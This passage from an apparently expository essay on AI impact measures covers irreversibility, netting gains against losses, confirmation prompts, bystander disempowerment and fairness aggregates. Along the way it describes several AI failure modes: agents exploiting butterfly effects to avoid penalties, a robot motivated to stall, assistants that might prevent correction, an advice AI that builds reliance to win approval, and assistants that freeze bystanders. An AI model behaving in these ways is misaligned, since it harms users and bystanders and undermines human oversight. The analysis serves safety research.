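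The theory also implies that irreversible steps are hard to avoid through better choices alone. If 80 per cent of a task's actions can be freely undone, a run of 50 actions should contain at least 10 that cannot. *Revisable by Design* proposes changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function or moving the permanent steps to the end of the job.

Some designers do use bans, with a threshold above zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies the commands that AI agents send to other software by how reversible they are, describes an existing system, POLAR. Before a command runs, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and rejects the command if its reversibility is too low. *Can You Undo It?* instead uses a register in which each command's class is declared beforehand. It also treats information disclosure explicitly, which matters because an agent that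 emails a confidential file can delete the message afterwards, but the recipient may already have read it.

### Losses that nobody counts

The proof assumes that losing access to any state counts as a loss. A designer will more often measure loss over a list of tasks, and an irreversible action can then have zero loss. Suppose the robot paints Mara's cream-coloured wall white and she has no way of getting the old paint. If no task on the list depends on the colour, she can still do everything listed. The part of the proof showing that reversible actions have zero loss still holds, but the part showing that irreversible actions always cause a loss does not.

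People often want an agent to be able to take some irreversible actions. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues count it as an advantage that their reward preserves future tasks whether or not the present task requires irreversible actions. A robot that breaks eggs for an omelette takes very few options from its owner if eggs are delivered every morning and the only listed tasks are tomorrow's. The danger is that the list may leave out tasks that matter. If the papers include letters from Mara's grandmother, and the listed tasks concern only invoices and tax returns, the agent isn't penalised for shredding the letters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which future tasks are likely. That should work better for common tasks than for rare ones, such as rereading a letter once in ten years.

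The choice of baseline can also allow an irreversible action. If the baseline is a state b other than the present state s, the same proof works with b in place of s, so the total loss is zero exactly when Mara can get from s′ to b. The limit then protects her ability to bring about what would have happened, which may differ from her ability to restore what she had. If the landlord will throw the papers away tonight, shredding them this afternoon counts as no loss if the comparison is made tomorrow, although it takes away an afternoon in which she might have rescued them.

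The general version also explains why the reachability agent didn't put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt when delay didn't count. A whole vase can still be broken later, so rescuing it causes no loss.

Reversible actions cause the opposite problem, since they can remove options while they last. A robot that borrows Ben's drill for an hour has done nothing irreversible. Without discounting, it could keep the drill all year and incur no penalty, provided that Ben could eventually get it back. Discounting penalises the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a task that Ben could have done in one minute scores 0.99, and an hour's delay lowers that score to 0.54.

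Another solution is to list options with deadlines. If one of Ben's options is "bench finished by eleven" and the robot has the drill until noon, Ben loses that option permanently. So whether the borrowing counts as irreversible depends on whether the description of the world includes the time.

### What if every action is irreversible?

If the description of a state includes the time or the position of every air molecule, nobody can ever restore an earlier state. Mara will never again be in exactly the state she was in a second ago, even if the robot does nothing. With the present state as the baseline, standing still therefore causes a loss too, and a limit of zero rules out every action, including doing nothing.

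The usual reply is to describe the world less finely. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, raised the problem of the air molecules, and she answered that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that matter to people. If people care whether a vase is red or green, the description has to distinguish red from green, but it can ignore where the vase's molecules are. She hoped designers could take such features from inside a trained system, since a household robot that has learned to handle objects for people should have some internal representation of vases and plates. She hadn't tried this, and a robot trained to lay tables might well learn to tell plates from bowls but not a love letter from a receipt.

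A coarse description is safe only if the states it merges leave people with the same abilities. A description that merged a glass of water with one containing a tasteless poison, because they look alike, would give the poisoning a loss of zero. A description can also be too detailed. Mara can replace six broken eggs by going to the shop, but then she has less money than before. Unless the description also ignores small differences in money, the replacement doesn't restore the old state, and a strict limit forbids breaking the eggs.

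Another reply is to keep the fine detail but give it little weight. This can work for a penalty. If all the arrangements of air molecules together have a weight of 0.01 and the penalty weight is 30, losing every one of them adds only 0.3 to the agent's penalty. Small weights don't help with a ban on all loss, because any loss with a positive weight is still above zero. The weights would have to be exactly zero, which amounts to using a coarser description.

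Comparing the result with inaction is useful only after somebody has made the description coarse enough for the futures with and without the robot's action to overlap. The comparison should discount changes that happen whether or not the robot acts, such as the clock running on and Mara's eggs getting older. But because of the chaos that troubled Lindner and colleagues, the future in which the robot moved and the one in which it stood still may soon have no exact state in common. Mara then loses just as many exact states if the robot lifts a finger as if it breaks a vase.

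The best reply, in effect, drops the requirement of exact reversal. Many different states satisfy the goal "There is a whole vase on the table." Mara can still achieve it tomorrow, although the air will be different and she will be a day older. If the robot breaks her only vase, she can't achieve it in any future open to her. A measure that counts such goals still distinguishes a broken vase from a room where only the air has been disturbed. With a limit of zero, it forbids the loss of options that somebody thought worth describing, which is a much weaker guarantee than a ban on irreversible actions.

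Butterfly effects, where small actions have large effects that are hard to predict, remain an unsolved problem. Krakovna described a robot that serves Charlie apricots instead of biscuits at breakfast so that he will vote differently. If the measure ignores these effects, an agent with enough foresight can use them to cause irreversible changes without a penalty, but if it counts them, almost any action may have a large impact. She thought that agents whose reasons people can understand might be less able to exploit butterfly effects, but she didn't know whether this would work.

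### Asking instead of refusing

A ban on irreversible actions also blocks the ones that the person it protects may want. If Mara wants her papers shredded, a robot with a limit of zero total loss will refuse however often she repeats the order. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot designed to increase a person's power instead asks whether she is sure, and then obeys.

In their model, one person wants the robot to do either A or B. Each time she gives an order or a confirmation, she makes a mistake with probability ε and says the wrong thing. The robot first commits itself to a number k. It will act once she has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If her answers disagree, the procedure starts again. She gets what she wants in a given round if all k answers are right, which has the probability p = (1 − ε)^k. The round ends without a decision with the probability q = 1 − p − ε^k. Each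 answer takes one time step, and delay reduces the value of the result by a factor γ per step. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is therefore

C = γ^k p / (1 − γ^k q)

Heitzig and Potham calculate the best k for an error rate of 10 per cent and γ = 0.99. The formula gives the following values.

| Orders needed in all (k) | Discounted chance of getting what she wants | Chance that the robot does the wrong thing | Average number of steps |
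|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.02% | 6.1 |

The best number of orders to require is 2, so the robot asks once before it acts. Requiring a third would reduce errors further, but the extra delay would outweigh the benefit. If the person is in a hurry (γ = 0.9), the robot obeys at once. A higher error rate doesn't always lead to more questions. At 30 per cent the best number is 3, but at 48 per cent it falls back to 2, because she then often fails to confirm a correct order.

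The exact number depends on small modelling choices. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which contains an earlier form of the result, gives 3 for the same error rate and discount factor. The results differ because the earlier formula leaves out the delay of the last round.

The assumption that mistakes are independent matters more. People who see a confirmation box many times a day tend to click "yes" without reading it. If the second answer always repeats the first, asking again catches no mistakes, and the extra step lowers the discounted chance from 0.891 to 0.882. The robot would then do better to obey immediately, or to ask in a way that makes her think again.

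Irreversibility plays no part in this calculation. Both A and B end the game, and the robot in the proof cares only about the person's power at the present moment, so it asks only because she may have misspoken. Heitzig and Potham bring in irreversibility through a verbal argument. Once the robot has carried out an irreversible order, she can no longer change her mind, so a delay lets her keep the choice for longer. According to the 2025 paper, a robot that also cares about her later power will ask more often for this reason. This offers some protection against rash decisions, but it also gives the robot a motive to stall. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, because a goal that it never lets her attain adds nothing to her power.

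*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* presents a similar rule from planning research. The agent can refer an action to a human before taking it if the action is irreversible, reversible only with luck, or too costly to reverse with certainty.

Both proposals leave open whom the agent should ask. Heitzig and Potham's proof covers only one person, who both gives the orders and lives with the results. Suppose Mara's manager tells the robot to shred her papers and confirms the order when it asks. Asking protects the manager from a misspoken order, but Mara still loses her papers. A limit on Mara's total loss would have stopped the robot from shredding them.

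## What does netting gains against losses permit?

Netting lets the options an action opens make up for those it closes. The main argument for it is that many useful actions destroy something. A surgeon who replaces a worn hip permanently removes the top of the patient's thigh bone. Building a house on a field ends its use as a football pitch.

A limit of zero on total loss forbids both. A penalty on total loss may allow them, but only if the designer has set a high enough reward for the task, because the measure leaves out everything the patient gains. Suppose that after the operation she can no longer run, but she can climb stairs, garden and do four other things that she couldn't do before. A surgical robot gets a reward of 10 for operating, and the penalty weight is 20 per option. With a penalty on total loss, the robot scores 10 − 20 = −10 and doesn't operate. With a penalty on net change,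 her net gain of five options raises the score to 10 + 20 × 5 = 110, so the robot operates.

### When one person's goal is still unknown

Gains and losses also add up when an agent works for one person and doesn't yet know what she wants. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe this situation as a game between a human and an assistant:

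1. The human has a goal. The assistant knows which goals are possible and how likely each one is, but not which one she has.
2. At some moment, the human tells the assistant her goal in full. Nothing the assistant does affects when this happens.
3. From then on, the assistant pursues that goal as well as it can.

The problem is how the assistant should behave while it waits. Turner and colleagues prove that it should balance the reward it can expect now against its ability to achieve the possible goals later. If the human has the same chance p of speaking at every step, the best policy maximises

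(1 − p) × average reward of the present state + p × average optimal value of the present state

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages cover all the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. An average lets a gain for one goal cancel a loss for another.

One of their illustrations is an Uber driver waiting for a customer. Suppose a driver in a suburb can reach a suburban customer in 5 minutes and one in the city centre in 20, and 80 per cent of customers are in the centre. The expected journey is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17 minutes. If the driver moves to the centre, it drops to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 minutes. Moving makes suburban customers harder to reach, but a driver who stayed for that reason would take nine minutes longer on average to reach a customer. Only one customer will call, so either the gain or the loss will occur, but not both.

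Turner and colleagues also rewrite the objective in the form of an impact penalty:

average reward − p / (1 − p) × average of (value in the baseline − value now)

This penalty measures net change because the difference keeps its sign, so gains offset losses. The chance that the human speaks at each step determines the penalty weight, which is 1/9 for a 10 per cent chance and 1 for a 50 per cent chance. As always with net change, the baseline (here, following some default policy from the start) doesn't affect which action is best.

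This is a good argument for netting among one person's possible goals, but it doesn't cover netting between people. The proof weights possible goals by their probability, and only one of those goals is real. When Ann and Ben share a workshop, both have real goals at the same time. If an action helps Ann and harms Ben, the average doesn't describe either person's prospects, since Ben is certain to lose.

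The formula also measures the assistant's ability rather than the human's. That makes sense if the human will achieve her goal through the assistant, but the hip patient wants to climb the stairs herself. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximises its own ability may prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it. Neither can happen in the game, because the human always gets to speak at the appointed time.

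They also don't claim to have settled how to treat gains. They call the choice between counting signed differences, only decreases or absolute differences "more of an art than a science", and they don't derive any existing impact measure as a solution of the game.

Their experiments don't settle it either. They compared an agent penalised for absolute change with an unpenalised one, scoring both as if a human had revealed a new goal after ten steps. In a grid world with a box that can get stuck in a corner, the penalised agent scored higher for 780 of 1,000 random goals. In another, where a person walks up and down in the agent's way, it scored higher for only 493, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They also tried the penalty without the absolute value, which produced the same behaviour. But the formula as printed subtracts net gains from the agent's reward, whereas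 their proof supports adding them, so neither version tested the objective that the game supports.

### Harm with just enough good to balance it

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent may balance harm with just enough good when it is given their negative-change reward, which gives no credit above the starting level. This limit applies to each value function separately, so the agent can offset harm only with good that affects the same value function. The good must also be easy for the agent to do.

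Suppose a robot saves 6 units of reward by driving over Ben's seedlings, which lowers the value of his prospects by 4. It can also sharpen his tools, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the value of his prospects by 4. The two effects add up, and the weight on Ben's value is 2. The robot's total reward under three measures is as follows.

| Robot's choice | Negative change, one value function for Ben | Net change | Total loss, seedlings and tools scored separately |
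|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive over the seedlings | 6 − 8 = −2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Sharpen the tools | −1 | −1 + 8 = 7 | −1 |
| Both | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 − 8 = −3 |

With the negative-change reward, the robot sharpens the tools and drives over the seedlings. With net change, it sharpens the tools but spares the seedlings. Sharpening is worth 7 whatever happens to the seedlings, so driving over them would still lose the robot 8 to save 6. With total loss, it neither sharpens the tools nor drives over the seedlings.

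Each improvement for Ben earns the robot credit only below the ceiling, so the robot has no reason to sharpen the tools until it has done some damage to make up for. A limit creates the same incentive. If the designer only requires that Ben's net change not fall below zero, the robot can again do the damage, sharpen the tools and keep 5 units. Full netting, with a weight instead of a limit, removes this particular incentive.

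Penalising net change may not prevent a harm when the good is impossible without it. If the only plank in the workshop has to become either a ramp or a shelf, net change permits the loss of the shelf whenever the gain from the ramp is larger. The result then depends on whether the person actually wants the listed gains.

### Losses to other people and at other times

An office building has one lift, and a robot wants to reserve it for deliveries. The 59 people who can use the stairs would each gain one option, a hot lunch at their desk. Ann can't use the stairs and would lose 20 options, one for each room upstairs. The net change is 59 − 20 = +39, so the robot takes the lift. If Ann had only 15 colleagues, the net change would be −5 and the lift would stay open to her. Ann would lose the same 20 options in either case, but netting permits that loss when enough other people gain.

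Netting gains against losses also requires comparable units for everyone. Designers could adjust the scales with the caring coefficients, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the right values may be hard to determine. A wrong scale makes the robot too careful or too careless about one person under total loss, and under net change it can also make an overall loss count as an overall gain.

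Netting losses against later gains can turn a trade between two periods of one person's life into a trade between two people. Suppose a robot closes Mara's workshop for 30 days to enlarge it. She could do ten tasks there before the work and can do twelve afterwards. Ignoring discounting, she loses 10 × 30 = 300 task-days during the work and then gains two a day, so she breaks even 150 days after the workshop reopens. If her lease ends 100 days after it reopens, she has lost 300 task-days and gained 200, and the later gains go to the next tenant.

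Discounting makes later losses easier to outweigh. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a task that somebody can't do for one day a year from now counts as only 0.026 of a task lost for a day today. One extra task that somebody can do today can therefore outweigh 39 such losses a year from now.

### When an assistant's user gains and a bystander loses

The experiments of Yang and colleagues with bystanders use a measure that nets over time. At each step, they estimate a person's empowerment over the next three steps. They add up these scores over the episode, with discounting, and define

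disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

The trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the result is above zero. The user's gains don't enter the formula, so they can't cancel the bystander's losses, but the bystander's own later gains can. The episodes last 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the assistant takes 2 bits from the bystander at each of the first ten steps and then adds 1 bit at each of the remaining 40, the bystander ends up 10.8 bits ahead after discounting. That episode counts as harmless, although the bystander may have been almost helpless for a fifth of it.

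Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the losses win. They call an action a *local tradeoff* if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how often the trained assistant chooses such actions beyond what the reference assistant would do, summed over the episode with discounting. Let ε be the most that everything else about the trained assistant's behaviour can add to the bystander's total. The bystander then loses on balance if

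η × δ_B > ε

For example, if η is 5 and δ_B is 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits from these actions. If other effects can add at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. If they could add up to 3 bits, the theorem would not show whether the bystander ends up worse off.

This result holds however much the user gains. In one special case, the assistant closes a narrow passage, which leaves the bystander fewer places to go and gives the user more control. The theorem is less useful for prediction, because ε has to cover every effect that might offset the losses, including the effects of leading everybody to different parts of the grid. Finding ε would therefore require measuring most of what the theorem is supposed to predict.

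Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn 1 point on arrival and get a new goal. Boxes and walls stand in the way. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander less empowered than an assistant acting at random did.

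| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives are small enough to be due to chance in the top two rows, but not in the bottom two. Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the layouts alone can't explain why one assistant did so much more damage.

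Greater capability didn't always make things worse. When the assistant that maximises empowerment could move any box, not just adjacent ones, its rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that it then had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They also suggest that freezing was so harmful with the other objective because an assistant that infers the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. The empowerment calculation already models the bystander as moving at random, so an assistant using it has less reason to freeze anybody. These explanations fit the observed behaviour, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them separately.

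The rates also depend on how the researchers generated the layouts and estimated empowerment. Their program always places the user where boxes can trap it, so an assistant always has something to do. Their estimate simulates all three agents moving at random from each state the assistant produces. It reflects how the boxes restrict the bystander, but it can miss how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's moves, even though their definition of empowerment was meant to include those responses. Because the measure nets gains against losses over time, the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off at some point may be higher than these rates but can't be lower.

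Measures that ignore gains have trouble with one case. The bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant could move the box at any time but never does, because the user's goal never appears on the bystander's square. If the baseline is doing nothing, the total loss is zero, since the bystander would have been trapped anyway. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment only because their reference assistant moves boxes at random and may free the bystander. An agent rewarded for net change would have a reason to free the bystander even with a baseline of doing nothing.

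### Adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment

As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which a person must collect a key before entering the goal square. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

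The improvement appears to be measured against the assistant that served only the user. If so, it doesn't show that the bystander recovered everything lost to that assistant. But in one layout they present in detail, both people did better than with an assistant acting at random.

Adding the scores lets one person's gain offset another's loss. This helped the bystander because the original objective gave the bystander no weight. But suppose that blocking a passage gives the user 1 bit and costs the bystander 0.8 bits. The sum rises by 0.2, so the assistant blocks the passage. If the bystander's score had a weight of 1.5, the sum would fall by 0.2 and the assistant would leave the passage open. Even with that weight, the assistant would block the passage if the user gained 1.3 bits.

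Yang and colleagues used equal weights and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They also note that the method becomes harder to use with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each can take. The trial didn't include an assistant penalised only for the bystander's losses, so it shows that netting can be better than ignoring bystanders, but not that netting is better than a penalty on total loss.

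### Help received against independence lost

Netting one person's gains against her own losses is harder to judge when the help creates dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mathematically models an AI that can only give advice. A fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what she would have done anyway. Each message that encourages reliance closes a fixed share of the gap between ε and 1. If the share is a tenth, two such messages raise ε from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

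The model measures her power by what she can *guarantee*, meaning the value she can secure by her own choices even if the advice is as bad as possible. The index of her loss has three parts:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − help received

Displacement is the drop so far in what she could achieve alone. The lost guarantee is what she could achieve alone minus what she can guarantee now that she follows a share ε of the advice. Help received is how much better she does with the actual advice than with the worst possible advice.

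Suppose she chooses every day between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. She would always choose the hard task alone, and her adviser always recommends it too. ε has reached 0.9. She gets 1 a day, as she would alone, but she can guarantee only 0.1. The index is 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Someone who has never asked for advice also has an index of 0. But if the adviser began to recommend the easy task, the person who relies on it would drop to an average of 0.1 a day, and the other would lose nothing.

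Oberman subtracts the help so that a useful adviser doesn't count as harmful, and reports the lost guarantee as a separate term. A penalty based only on the total would place no limit on how dependent the adviser could make people, as long as its advice remained good.

The AI may have a reason to build reliance even if nobody intends it to. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI earns approval, and people who rely on it more approve of it more. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now and closes 1 per cent of the gap to full reliance. Starting from no reliance, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the extra approval totals 0.097 units over the next 14 rounds and 0.102 over the next 15. The AI therefore builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

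The measured loss also depends on when it is assessed. Suppose a person's situation is worth 1 per round, and in each round the adviser has a 5 per cent chance of steering her into a permanent situation worth 0 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, her whole future is worth 10 at the start. The expected loss is 3.1 when assessed at the start, because losses far in the future count for little, but 9.2 out of 10 when assessed 50 rounds later. Whether a later benefit offsets the harm depends on which of these figures it has to match.

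The guarantee is a demanding standard. Few people could guarantee good health against the worst possible doctor, and most don't feel powerless because of it. The calculation also assumes that she never uses what the messages say to form her own plan, such as ignoring an adviser whose answers have become absurd. Oberman acknowledges that the calculation overstates the loss for someone who does.

Measuring power against the worst case is a deliberate choice, based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not they use it. On this view, help can't make up for lost independence, because the person remains at the mercy of whoever provides the help. But someone who cares mainly about how her life actually goes may reasonably accept less independence in return for help.

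### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

Economists have a test that resembles net change. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed to count a policy as an improvement if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. The usual defence is that almost every useful project makes somebody worse off. A new bus lane takes parking spaces from the street's residents, and if each of them had a veto, the city would never build one. Over many projects, the people who lose from one will gain from others, so everybody may end up better off than if everybody had a veto.

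That defence assumes that losses are spread across people. An AI system that follows the same policy in a thousand buildings may take the lift from the wheelchair user in each. Options are also harder to transfer than money. Ann can't give Ben her new access to the pottery room to make up for the bench he lost. If she compensates him in some other way, Ben has no overall loss, and a penalty on total loss that nets within each person also permits the ramp. The two measures give different results for the ramp only when nobody compensates Ben.

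The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses in this way treats separate people as if they were one. The hip patient who gives up running becomes able to climb stairs, but Ben gets nothing in return for his bench. Robert Nozick argued similarly a few years later that when we sacrifice one person for the good of society, the benefit goes to other individuals, not to some larger being.

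Defenders of adding up gains and losses across people reply that those who would gain are separate individuals too. If the robot protects Ben's two tasks by not building the ramp, Ann stays shut out of the pottery room, and the fact that she and Ben are different people doesn't make up for that. It is also hard to explain why harming fifty people is worse than harming one without adding up harms across people. Total loss doesn't avoid this dispute, since it adds up losses across people and leaves out only the gains.

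The choice of baseline can make the two measures agree. Before the ramp, Ann and Ben have four tasks each, and afterwards she has seven and he has two. If the baseline is doing nothing, and gains and losses are netted within each person, the ramp has a total loss of 2 and doing nothing has a total loss of 0. If the baseline is instead the best each person could have had under any available action, doing nothing means a loss of 3 for Ann and the ramp means a loss of 2 for Ben, so the ramp has the smaller total loss. Nobody can gain relative to this second baseline, so the action with the smallest total loss always has the highest net change.

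Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, examines a rule of this kind in population ethics, where decisions affect which people will exist. The rule is to minimise total harm, and harm to someone with a good life is the gap between that life and the best one the person could have had. In one case, there are three options:

| Option | Anne's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total harm |
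|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Never exists | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

The rule requires option 1, although option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Option 2 counts as harming Bob by 990 only because option 3 would have made his life even better, though it would have been terrible for Anne. Without option 3, the rule would require option 2.

The problem doesn't carry over to an ordinary impact measure. If the baseline is doing nothing and the same people exist whatever the robot does, an action that is at least as good for everybody as another can't have a higher total loss. But the case is a reason not to measure losses from the best available alternative when an action may affect who exists.

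Consent offers a possible way out, but its effect depends on whose consent the rule requires. Campbell discusses a rule by the philosopher Joe Horton that combines consent with sums of well-being. When the same people exist in every case, a person can reasonably object to an action if she hasn't consented to it and some alternative is better for her, has a higher total, and is itself open to no reasonable objection. If each task counts as one unit of well-being, Ben can't reasonably object to the ramp even if he hasn't consented to his loss, because the total is 9 with the ramp and 8 without it. Ann can reasonably object if the robot doesn't build the ramp, unless she has agreed to give up her gain.

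People who stress the separateness of persons would want Ben's refusal to count. Surgeons ask for consent even when they expect the patient to benefit, and Ben isn't expected to benefit at all. Critics reply that a veto lets anyone block a project to extract concessions, and that an assistant often can't ask the bystanders because it doesn't know who they are. Bargaining may help when it can ask. If Ann offers to build Ben's bench from other wood and he accepts, Ben himself decides that the gain makes up for the loss. Otherwise, the designer has to decide in advance which losses the assistant may impose without consent, perhaps only those below a certain size.

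## Can a measure accept some trade-offs and refuse others?

Designers can build a measure that accepts some trade-offs and refuses others. Under a measure of total loss, Ann's gain of access to the pottery room does nothing to offset Ben's loss of the bench and bird table, while a measure of net change counts her gain in full. Several rules fall between these two, some weighting people differently and others taking account of how much each person already has.

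### A separate weight for each person

In the garden example of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the AI has a separate caring coefficient for each person. Alice loses 20 if the flowers are trampled, and the AI loses 50 if it builds the fence. Suppose walking round the garden takes 4 extra steps, with a loss of 1 per step, and the AI gives Bob the same weight as itself. If Alice's coefficient is below 0.2, the AI walks across the flowers, because her weighted loss is less than the 4 it would lose by walking round. Between 0.2 and 2.7, it walks round but lets Bob trample the flowers. Above 2.7, it builds the fence, because Alice's weighted loss from Bob's walk exceeds the 50 the AI loses by building it plus the 4 Bob loses by walking round.

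The coefficients set a fixed rate for trading Ben's tasks against Ann's. The ramp gives Ann three more tasks overall and takes two from Ben, so it raises the weighted sum as long as Ben's weight is less than 1.5 times Ann's. If his weight is ten times hers, his two tasks count as much as 20 of hers, but a project that took those two and gave her 21 would still raise the sum. The rate is also the same whether Ben loses two tasks out of four or two out of forty. The harm-aversion weight of Richens and colleagues has the same limitation.

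A designer could also use a negative coefficient to make the agent deliberately reduce somebody's well-being or freedom to act, a possibility Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn about.

### Protecting whoever has least

Another of their rewards counts only the prospects of the worst-off person. Economists call this the *maximin* rule, because it maximises the minimum. In the workshop, the person with the fewest tasks has four before the ramp and two afterwards. The robot therefore leaves the plank alone, and would do so even if Ann gained a thousand tasks.

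If Ben had started with twelve tasks and lost two, Ann would still have the lowest number, which would rise from four to seven, so the robot would build the ramp. But it would also build a ramp that raised Ann from four tasks to five and cut Ben from twelve to six, because Ben's losses don't count as long as he still has more tasks than Ann.

The caring coefficients can backfire because the formula multiplies each person's value by their coefficient before taking the minimum. In the researchers' examples, every step carries a penalty, so the values are negative. A higher coefficient then lowers a person's score, and the agent gives that person more priority. With positive values, such as a number of tasks, a higher coefficient has the opposite effect. If Ann and Ben both have four tasks and the designer doubles Ben's coefficient to protect him, his score becomes 8 while Ann's stays at 4,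 so the agent looks after only Ann.

A related reward uses the worst case instead of the worst-off person. Suppose Ann's prospects are worth 5 for certain, while Ben's are worth 10 with a probability of 99 per cent and 0 otherwise. Ben's average is 9.9, so the worst-off rule protects Ann. The worst-case rule takes the lowest value that has any chance of being right, so it protects Ben, who has a 1 per cent chance of getting 0. In the doll example, an agent with this reward leaves the doll where the longest walk anybody faces is as short as possible. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest the rule for avoiding rare disasters. But one far-fetched entry in the list of value functions can determine everything the agent does for others.

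Alamdari and colleagues mention a milder rule, the *generalised Gini* function, which gives larger weights to people with lower expected returns. Suppose whichever of Ann and Ben is worse off gets a weight of 2 and the other gets 1. The weighted total is 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 before the ramp and 2 × 2 + 7 = 11 after it, so the robot doesn't build. If Ben instead starts with twelve tasks and ends with ten, the total rises from 2 × 4 + 12 = 20 to 2 × 7 + 10 = 24, and the robot builds. The designer no longer has to decide in advance whether Ann or Ben deserves more protection.

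In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne ask whether a theory can give the worse-off some priority without making it absolute. Such a theory would fall between utilitarianism, which gives them no priority, and rules that favour even a very small benefit to them over very large benefits to others.

*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that two conditions on how we rank outcomes together force us to accept maximin, which favours the worst-off person even when a tiny gain for them imposes a substantial sacrifice on any number of others. The first condition is that no number of tiny gains to well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. The second is that our ranking of two outcomes stays the same if we copy every person the same number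 of times. A designer who keeps the second condition but rejects maximin therefore has to let enough small gains to well-off people outweigh a much larger loss to the worst-off person.

### An aggregate that gives the powerful less credit

Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that does let small gains add up, but gives less credit for a gain the more power its recipient already has. They start from each person's power I in bits, which is log₂ k for somebody with k reliable goals. The aggregate is

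P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

where ξ is a number above 0 that sets the strength of inequality aversion. Each person adds a term that shrinks as that person's power grows, and P rises when the sum of the terms falls. With ξ = 1, somebody with k reliable goals adds 1/k.

| Reliable goals | Power | Term with ξ = 1 | Term with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
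| 4 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.016 |

With ξ = 1, going from one goal to two lowers a person's term by 0.5, while going from four to eight lowers it by only 0.125. If a person already has four goals, gaining more can lower the sum by at most 0.25, no matter how many they gain.

The same trade can therefore raise or lower P, depending on how many bits each person starts with. The blocked passage gives the user 1 bit and takes 0.8 bits from the bystander. If both start with 3 bits, the sum of the terms rises from 0.25 to 0.28, so P falls. If the user starts with 1 bit and the bystander with 5, the sum falls from 0.53 to 0.30, so P rises.

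### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think an aggregate should meet. The main ones are as follows.

- **Anonymity:** P depends on how much power people have, but not on who has it. This rules out a separate coefficient for each person.
- **Independence:** people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher.
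- **Disempowerment focus:** adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change P.
- **Delay invariance:** if everybody's chance of attaining every goal shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same.
- **Inequality aversion:** moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided that the giver doesn't end up with less than the receiver.
- **Limited trade-off:** some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started with the same power.

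Anonymity and independence lead to a sum with one term per person. Delay invariance then restricts the curve each term can follow. Shrinking every chance by the same factor removes the same number of bits from each person, and only three kinds of curve leave the ranking unchanged: a straight line, one that rises ever faster, and one that levels off.

Inequality aversion rules out the straight line and the accelerating curve, because under either one, moving power to a weaker person doesn't improve the total. Limited trade-off rules out the same two, because both rise without limit, so a large enough gain could make up for any loss. Heitzig and Potham therefore need only one of the two conditions.

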